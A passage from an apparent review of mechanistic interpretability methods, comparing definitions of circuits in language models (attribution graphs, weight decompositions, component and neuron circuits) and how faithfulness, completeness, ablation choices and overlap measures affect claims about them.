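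4. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most affect the output. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. What remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar latents by hand.

The corrections guarantee the exact match in the second step, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The transcoder may compute the same answer in a different way from the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test a graph by changing latents in the original model and checking whether later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

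Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the latents for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Adding 9 to itself would give that 8. But reversing the latents for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, and they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment supports the claim that the two paths are separate better than it supports any detailed account of what happens on them. Across prompts, the effects of the interventions mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs.

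Freezing attention would hide an important step in the Mary prompt. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph could show information about "Mary" reaching the final token, but it would not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", which is why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". An attribution graph and a component circuit for the same sentence could therefore show different steps as the most important without either containing an error.

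### Pieces of the weights

Each definition so far uses either the units of the architecture or latents that researchers fitted to activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead divide up the weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, plus a small remainder. Each simple matrix is built from two vectors, u and v. Given an activation vector x, it outputs u scaled by how much x points along v, or u(v·x). Most of the simple matrices they found in attention weights span several heads.

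Any matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways, so training has to select a useful decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues want only a few pieces to be necessary at any given token. Alongside the pieces, they train a second network to predict each piece's importance, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 has to stay, while ablating a piece with importance 0, partly or completely, should leave the output unchanged.

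They also require that removing any combination of the unimportant pieces leaves the result unchanged. Suppose piece A raises the score of "her" by 3 and piece B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes all the unimportant pieces together would count both as unimportant. But removing only A lowers the score by 3, and removing only B raises it by 3, so both are important under the stricter rule.

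There are far too many combinations to check, so each round of training samples some of them:

1. Each piece gets a multiplier between its predicted importance and 1. A piece with importance 0.4 can be scaled down to 0.4 but no further.
2. One set of multipliers is random.
3. An adversary picks another set. It uses gradients to search for the allowed multipliers that move the model's predictions furthest from the original ones.
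4. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance network so that neither set changes the predictions much. Other penalties keep the number of important pieces low and favour pieces that matter only rarely.

Without the stricter rule, a decomposition could match the model's output perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate piece for every training input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. Using the right piece each time would amount to using a lookup table. The stricter rule excludes this decomposition because it requires the other pieces to be harmless in any combination, and pieces built for other inputs would disturb the answer.

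They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method produced about 10,000 regularly used pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. They then traced individual prompts as graphs. Each node is a piece at a particular token, and each edge combines the earlier piece's activation and importance with the later piece's sensitivity to it.

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the graph for this prediction with and without an adversary:

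| | Pruned without an adversary | Pruned with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces left in the graph | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" using only these pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability when an adversary chooses how much of the other pieces to leave in | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other recognises the verb "lost". The graph gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for an answer and still leave out most of the computation that normally produces it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier work on finding subgraphs, since few methods choose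 ablations adversarially.

The decomposition covers nearly the whole network, but each graph covers one prompt. Robustness is meant to connect the two levels. If two sets of pieces each explain a different prompt, the model should still answer both prompts correctly when it keeps the pieces from both sets. These sets can overlap. When "prince" and "his" replace "princess" and "her", 95 of the 150 pieces appear again at the same tokens.

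So far the robustness is limited. The model's predictions had moved from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of search by an adversary, and by 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny effects from pieces that are practically unused. They have no settled rule for where to stop, so the size of a circuit under this definition depends partly on how hard the adversary searches. Their graphs also record only how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

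### The Mary circuit in the weights

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a weight-level method to the Mary task. Their pieces have the same two-vector form, but they trained a sparse dictionary of activations at the same time. Each latent in the dictionary switches one piece on or off, which ties every piece to something the model represents. They divided each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 pieces, for a total of 442,368. To find edges between pieces, they took the dot product of the vector the first piece writes and the vector the second reads, then multiplied it by the first piece's average output at tokens where the second is active.

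The resulting account follows the same route as the original circuit, but inside the heads:

- **Head 3.0**, a duplicate token head, has an output piece that is active on repeated names and other repeated tokens.
- **Head 5.5**, an induction head, has a query piece that is active on names and a key piece that is active on the tokens after names. Removing the pair suppresses the head's usual attention pattern. One of its output pieces then passes on the induction signal.
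- **Head 8.6**, an S-inhibition head, receives both signals. The output pieces of heads 3.0 and 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to two of its value pieces, which respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones. Deleting one query piece and one key piece from this head's weights greatly reduced its attention to the S-inhibition position.
- **The name movers and negative name movers** receive the output of head 8.6 through pieces of their query matrices.

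Wang and colleagues showed that an S-inhibition head matters, and Cao and colleagues add detail to this head-level account by identifying particular parts of the head's query and key matrices that direct its attention. The evidence is stronger within heads, where deleting weights directly tests what produces an attention pattern, than for the links between heads, which rely more on interaction scores, gradient estimates and probes. Training used no information about the known circuit, but Cao and colleagues organised their analysis around the known head classes, so their results support the earlier account less than an independent rediscovery would.

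Some pieces are also too coarse for the explanation. Head 5.5 has a piece for "token following a name", but the full explanation requires one closer to "token after John". Cao and colleagues suggest that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

The two weight-level methods also use different criteria for what makes a piece genuine. Cao and colleagues left out the ablation training after finding that it had mixed or negative effects, so their pieces never had to pass the adversary's test. Their pieces were, however, easier to interpret in larger models. They gave a language model four examples where a piece was active and one where it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. For one matrix from Gemma 2 2B and one from Qwen3 8B, it succeeded 62% and 57% of the time with their pieces, but only 20% and 22% with pieces from the adversarial method, where guessing would give 20%. This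 test does not measure whether the pieces completely account for what the weights do, which the adversary was meant to check.

### A definition that every network satisfies

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define a circuit without choosing any particular unit. They start with a causal model, which has an input U, a number of hidden variables, and a function that computes each variable from the input and from variables earlier in the order. Such a model is a circuit of a network h on a task S if it meets three conditions:

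- the input ranges over the examples in S;
- the hidden variables take real values;
- a path leads from the input to some variable that equals h's output on every example in S.

Every network has a circuit in this sense, because a single variable, v₁ = h(U), is enough. For the Mary task, that circuit would be one node that takes the sentence and returns the scores for the next token. At the other extreme, every neuron could be a node. Adding a variable that affects nothing also produces a new circuit. Sun and Toneva don't require the smallest circuit, because finding it is computationally intractable.

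Under this definition, every network has a circuit for any task, so saying that one exists is uninformative. The definition is also stricter than usual practice in requiring the outputs to match exactly. The single node therefore qualifies as a circuit of GPT-2 small, but the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues does not, because it only approximates the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Causal scrubbing has a similar limiting case in the hypothesis that everything matters, which can never fail the test because it allows no replacements.

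Sun and Toneva can accept such a permissive definition because they want to compare networks, not explain one. In their framework, an interpretation is a simpler causal model that summarises a circuit, and two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. This comparison uses whole families of circuits, so it doesn't require finding a single correct one. Explaining a particular network requires further restrictions, such as what the nodes may be, how simple they must be, and which interventions the circuit must survive. The other definitions differ mainly in these restrictions.

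| Definition | Nodes | Edges | What it describes | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features joined by weights | Neurons or feature directions | Weights or virtual weights | The network in general | A node doesn't represent its supposed property, or the connected features never occur together |
| Component circuit | Heads and MLP blocks | Direct effects of one component on another | One task | The model does much worse with the rest ablated |
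| Sparse feature circuit | SAE latents and error terms | Estimated causal effects | One task or dataset | The model does much worse with the rest ablated, or the latents don't fit their labels |
| Attribution graph | Transcoder latents, tokens, errors and outputs | Activation times connecting weight | One prompt | Changing a latent in the original model has effects that the graph doesn't predict |
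| Interacting pieces of the weights | Two-vector pieces of weight matrices | Gradient attributions or interaction scores | The network for the pieces, one prompt or a body of text for the graph | Removing supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output |
| Formal causal graph | Any real-valued variables | Functional dependence | One task | The output differs from the network's on some example |

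## What does it take to show that a subgraph is a circuit?

A subgraph returned by a search algorithm or assembled by hand is at first only a hypothesis about the network. Wang and colleagues required their Mary circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal, and researchers still use these criteria, for example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). Testing any of the three involves removing parts of the model, so the result can depend on the removal method.

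### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. To put a number on this, they choose a measure m of the behaviour, such as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, normalise it as follows:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

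Here m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the circuit's, and m(∅) is the score with every component ablated. An f of 1 means the circuit matches the model on this measure, and an f of 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. If the model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the empty circuit 1, f is 3/4. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's score by the model's without subtracting the empty circuit's score from either, which would give 4/5.

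A high f shows that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but the circuit may not be necessary, because another part of the model may be able to do the same job. For example, suppose head A copies "Mary" to the output, and a backup head B does so only when A is missing, and slightly less well.

| Parts left running | m | f |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 5 | 1 |
| Only head A | 5 | 1 |
| Everything except A | 4 | 0.75 |
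| Everything except A and B | 1 | 0 |

A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but it is neither necessary nor complete. It isn't necessary because the model keeps three-quarters of the behaviour without it. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if, for any set K of its parts, the circuit without K does about as well as the model without K. If K is head A, the circuit's score falls to 1 but the model's falls only to 4. Someone who knew only the circuit would wrongly predict that disabling A in the model destroys the answer.

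Checking every subset K is impractical for a real circuit, since a circuit with 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) follows other recent work in using a simpler test, which removes the whole circuit and checks that performance collapses.

Adding B to the circuit makes it complete but seems to conflict with minimality, the requirement that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts, because removing B changes nothing as long as A works. Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping a part if removing it matters once some other set of parts is gone. B meets this test because it matters once A is gone. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several strengths of minimality. A locally minimal circuit stops working if it loses any single part, but it may still work after losing several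 at once, for example if two of them cancel each other out. The strongest type, a cardinally minimal circuit, has the fewest parts of any valid circuit.

Backup parts help explain why search methods produce faithful but incomplete circuits. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the inputs to a component as an OR gate if any one of them is enough, an AND gate if all are needed, and an adder if their effects add up. Most search methods use noising, which can miss edges of an OR gate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore also search by denoising, and classify the edges that only denoising finds as parts of OR gates. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, removing one such edge had little effect, as expected.

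Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a more extreme example in the same model. The model still favored the right name 86.7% of the time with everything set to zero except three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the right name less likely in the intact model. The three edges can evidently do most of the task in isolation, but this is weak evidence that the model normally does it that way.

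### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Zero ablation removes everything a part contributes, including output that is the same for every prompt. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across a set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation, also called resampling, replaces the part's output with its output from another prompt, so it removes only what differs between the two prompts.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, apply this to the Mary task. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. They suggest mean ablation for those who take that mechanism for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

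The choice of replacement activations can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations typically had a size of about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The neurons apparently supply a constant signal that the answer depends on, with no sign of information about a particular city. The zeroing result alone would have suggested that they help identify the capital.

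Even a network with a known program can have two correct circuits, depending on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights. One of them calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". In this model, an edge from the input to an attention head carries information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so under that method the edge belongs in the circuit. Because the information is the same for every input, counterfactual ablation leaves it intact, and the edge can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three search algorithms on this model. The algorithms used or approximated counterfactual ablation but were scored against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the counterfactual-ablation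 circuit instead, and made all three work with edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

The Mary circuit was similarly sensitive. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues identified six choices behind such a figure:

- the size of the units;
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or longer paths;
- the replacement value;
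- the token positions;
- whether to start from a clean or a corrupted prompt;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. The Mary circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. Testing single edges at the specified token positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, gave a median well above 100%.

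The score also depends on the order of averaging, so a threshold means little without the details of the calculation. Suppose the model scores "Mary" above the other name by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. With the second, Miller and colleagues found prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own margin is close to zero. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still averages per-prompt scores and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

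### What later benchmarks changed

When Miller and colleagues wrote, the field had no common standard. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) now standardizes many of the choices. It provides four tasks, with a fixed counterfactual prompt for each example, and compares methods for finding circuits instead of individual circuits. Each method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so researchers can't improve a result by choosing a favorable size.

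Mueller and colleagues also replaced the single faithfulness score with two, because researchers had been using the word for two different goals. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and it is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including any parts that work against the right answer. For example, a Mary circuit without the negative name movers might have an f of 1.2, which improves its performance ratio but adds an error of 0.2 to its distance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the distance penalizes methods for finding harmful components. Because these components have large effects, the methods include them in small circuits, which lowers f and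 makes the distance worse.

On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, one gradient-based method achieved a distance of 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual ablation and 0.29 with mean ablation, while random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual ablation. The result shows the advantage of using the same ablation for searching and testing, but doesn't show that counterfactual ablation is the right test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the benchmark, reports that it helps to combine several methods and to filter out components whose effects are unstable.

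More recent experiments have found problems that a fixed procedure doesn't solve. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a circuit's nodes, even if the search selected only a few of those edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They used circuits that four search methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models. The score compared the probabilities that the circuit and the full model gave to possible outputs. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better faithfulness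 score matched fewer of the model's answers.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement is expected because the two measures are different. They argue that ablation also contributes, since it gives the remaining parts unusual inputs, and a circuit may score well only because it still works on those inputs. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings selected for the test. No type of ablation was best throughout. On a task about comparing years, switching from counterfactual to zero ablation raised the share of wrong rankings among edited versions of a published circuit from 4.4% to 53.4%. But when they compared the published Mary circuit with edited versions of it, zero ablation ranked 3.9% of the pairs wrongly and mean ablation 33.9%.

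### Statistical tests of six published circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into statistical tests. Three are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the examples.
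- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should carry no information about which examples the full model does well on.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove an edge from them.

Shi and colleagues tested two hand-built circuits in Tracr models and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers. The hand-built circuits behaved as the criteria require, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. Two of the discovered circuits came from very small transformers. The one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the Mary circuit and a circuit for comparing years, came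 from GPT-2 small and passed none of the three tests. Removing about 20% of the Mary circuit's edges, or about half of the year-comparison circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

The two GPT-2 circuits are still far from arbitrary. In a more flexible test, both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than knocking out the same number of random edges from the rest of the model.

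A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test unless the data show a problem, so passing is easier with a small sample. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The results also depend on the ablation method. With counterfactual ablation, knocking out all of GPT-2 small hurt performance on the two tasks less than knocking out only the circuit. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation.

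### Do the criteria single out one explanation?

A circuit that passes every test could be one of many that do. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They distinguish two strategies. Researchers can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did, or they can start with a hypothesis about the algorithm and look for activations that implement it. To test such a match, researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs agree.

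One of the networks computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Using the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. These circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, so there were more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Using the second strategy, they found 159 mappings between algorithms and activations that passed the test perfectly.

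A single circuit can have several interpretations because its neurons take continuous values, while a logical explanation uses only "true" and "false". Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.3 count as true, and AND if the cutoff is 0.6. Either interpretation could be part of a correct explanation of how a network computes XOR, provided the interpretation of the later neurons changes to match.

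Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to about 910,000 in the largest. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in a network that classified images of handwritten digits.

These networks are tiny and have no attention, but the available evidence suggests that a pretrained language model can also have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the Mary task, adding a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that had only 96 edges in common. With the rest of the model set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name higher every time. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, so both also passed the simpler completeness test, which evidently doesn't rule out a second, largely separate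 circuit.

Yavuz found something similar with neurons, using two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with ones from a question about the first step alone often made the models answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

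### Are several valid explanations harmless?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict what the network will do and how it will respond to interventions. On this view, if two explanations make the same predictions, it may not matter which one we choose.

Makou and colleagues provide some support for this view. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, but the search had apparently picked different samples of edges from the same mechanism. Edges found with one type of word also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of performance.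 Swapping experiments also showed that the internal activations for common and rare words were interchangeable. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

Other differences between circuits are harder to dismiss. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeated the search for the Mary circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about how the model works. About 48% of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Even for two circuits of the same size, the statements differed about the layers 27% of the time, although this was less often than for random circuits (38%). The circuits were also functionally almost uncorrelated,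 so they were not simply different descriptions of one mechanism.

This evidence covers one task in one small model, and both the metric and the ablation method varied across settings. About half of the surviving circuits came from a metric that measures how much damage removing a circuit does, and the rest from other metrics, including one for sufficiency. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from measuring different properties of the same model. Holding the metric constant reduced the disagreement between full statements, which also covered circuit size, from 73% of pairs to 59%.

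The pragmatic reply also leaves open which interventions the explanations have to agree on. In the example with the backup head, a circuit with only head A and a circuit with both A and B give the same answer on every ordinary prompt. They predict different results if someone disables A, but a standard faithfulness test doesn't cover that case. The same problem could arise with an unusual prompt that stops A from working. Before treating two circuits as interchangeable, a researcher would have to compare their predictions for the changes that matter in practice, such as editing the model or using it on unfamiliar inputs.

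Even if an explanation agrees with the results of interventions, it may not show which algorithm the network uses. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so each predicts the effects of changing different things inside the network. If both pass their own tests, the results don't show which one describes the network better, or whether the question has an answer. Méloux and colleagues conclude that if understanding requires a unique explanation, the field may need stricter criteria.

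## Can circuits from different papers be compared?

Researchers usually compare two circuits by counting the parts they share. The count depends on the size of the circuits, the units chosen as nodes, the method used to score them and the prompts. Two circuits may therefore describe the same mechanism even if they share few parts. Circuits that have little to do with the tasks they are named after may also share many parts.

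### Overlap and chance

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts that circuits A and B share by the number of parts that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of nodes they share by the number of nodes that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no nodes. Two circuits of 100 nodes that share half their nodes have an index of only 50/150, or 0.33. Unequal sizes also limit how high the index can be, so a circuit of 20 nodes that lies entirely inside one of 100 nodes has an index of only 0.2.

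An index is hard to interpret without the value expected by chance, which rises with the size of the circuits. If two circuits each contain a random 10% of a network's 1,000 nodes, they share 10 nodes on average and cover 190 in total, so the index is about 10/190, or 0.05. For random circuits that each contain a fraction p of the nodes, the index is roughly p/(2 − p), which gives 0.18 at 30% and 0.33 at 50%. An index of 0.33 is therefore strong evidence of shared structure when each circuit covers a tenth of the network, but no evidence when each covers half, because chance alone would produce the same value.

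Some papers compare the overlap between two circuits with the overlap between two random sets of the same sizes. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the facts a model has learned, does this for all 19,900 possible pairs of 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large. The real circuits overlapped substantially more than the random sets.

### Heads and MLP blocks versus neurons

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still differ from one example to the next, or matter just as much for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if most of the same nodes recur across examples of a task, and specific if the task depends on it more than on the circuits of other tasks. They measured both properties in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary task, multiple-choice questions about the colours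 of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

They did everything twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and once with single MLP neurons:

1. For each of 1,000 examples, they scored every node and kept the top 10%.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits.
3. They measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
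4. They set the task's circuit to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. They then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference between the two drops is the specificity gap.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Mean specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

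Component circuits were consistent but not specific to their tasks. For example, removing the addition circuit hurt addition barely more than removing the circuit for science questions did. Neuron circuits mattered much more for their own task, but they were inconsistent, since nearly all the neurons in any one example's circuit were absent from the task's circuit.

Chance does not explain the neurons that did recur. If each example's circuit had been a random 10% of neurons, practically no neuron would have appeared in half of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would have been zero. Removing the recurring neurons also did far more damage than removing random ones, except on Boolean logic, where the extra damage was small, and on the Mary task, where accuracy did not change.

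Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from the type of component they contain. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, the circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. On average, two tasks' circuits shared 19 to 21 components, and each had two to four that the other lacked. But two sets of 23 MLP blocks chosen at random from the 26 would also share about 20. The overlap is therefore evidence that the method ranks MLP blocks above heads in this model, but it provides very little evidence about whether two tasks use the same algorithm.

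Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the circuit for the Mary task in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in both circuits because the model needs it for everything. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that has little to do with any particular task.

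One might expect latents to combine the advantages of both levels, since researchers train them to stand for single features. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with publicly available SAEs:

| Nodes in Gemma 2 2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
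| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The latent circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits but needed about a tenth as many nodes. Most of their advantage in reuse came from addition. Li and Subramani also tried SAEs with four times as many latents on three tasks, and reuse didn't increase.

The Mary task shows why reuse can be low even when the nodes are meaningful. Removing the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top latents instead lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name vary by example. We would expect this if "Mary" and "Alice" have different latents. Averaging a circuit over many names would then remove the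 nodes that produce the answer, whereas a name mover head stays because it copies any name.

A head-level circuit can describe a general operation such as copying, while a latent-level circuit can describe what the model copies in a particular sentence, so neither level is simply the right one. Two papers that work at different levels can both be correct about the Mary task and have no nodes in common. Converting the finer circuit into the coarser one is of limited help. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 2,242 neurons, and if they are spread over most of the 26 blocks, replacing each neuron with its block gives a circuit that includes most of the blocks.

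These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Two methods, one task

The reuse and specificity figures above come from a scoring method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages a gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts, much as Marks and colleagues did for latents. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching (RelP), which replaces this gradient with a signal computed under modified rules, such as treating attention patterns as constants.

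Both methods estimate the effect of patching a part, and both are in current use. Yet their component circuits for the Mary task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for the Mary task and addition had an index of 0.56. Someone who compared published circuits without checking the method could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which tasks use similar circuits.

The methods identify different types of component as important. On the Mary task in Gemma 2 2B, 95% of the EAP-IG circuit consisted of MLP blocks, while 81% of the RelP circuit consisted of attention heads. The first circuit suggests that MLP blocks perform most of the computation, and the second looks more like the account Wang and colleagues gave of GPT-2 small.

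Ablation gives some evidence for choosing between EAP-IG and RelP, but it is not decisive. Across models and tasks, removing an EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a matched random set did, by an extra 56% of baseline accuracy. For RelP circuits, the extra reduction was only 11%. However, the RelP circuits were slightly more specific, with a gap of 5.4 points. EAP-IG seems to favour parts that every task needs, so removing its circuits easily breaks a model, but they are hard to use for studying a particular task. The contrast between components and neurons held under both methods.

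### Three extracted objects and a tie-breaking rule

Natural language makes it hard to tell whether two circuits differ because the model works differently or because the wording changed. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, avoided this difficulty by using an artificial task. Their transformers, with about 416 million parameters, predicted the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a simple problem, the model has proofs of p and of q and must prove "p and q". In a compound problem, it must prove "(p and q) or r", which takes two rules. The rules stay fixed while the names and irrelevant premises change.

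From each model they extracted three objects, any of which a paper might call the circuit:

- a core circuit, a compact set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserves the prediction with the other candidates ablated;
- an extended support graph, which also includes the parts that read from the residual stream, write to it and direct attention;
- a pruning graph, the smallest tested set from a learned ranking that keeps the loss within a fixed budget.

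They then asked whether an ordinary model and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero had the same circuit. They compared each model's ten heads with the most connections in the extracted graph. On problems that both models solved, the two sets of heads had a Jaccard index of 0.67, which looks like good evidence of shared heads.

The overlap came almost entirely from ties. Many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties by list order. If 50 heads in each model are tied for the last eight places, the program picks the eight listed first in both models, whatever those heads do. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the graphs or the scores, the index fell to 0.03. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties at the cutoff, and its overlap was about 0.006, practically the same as for heads drawn at random.

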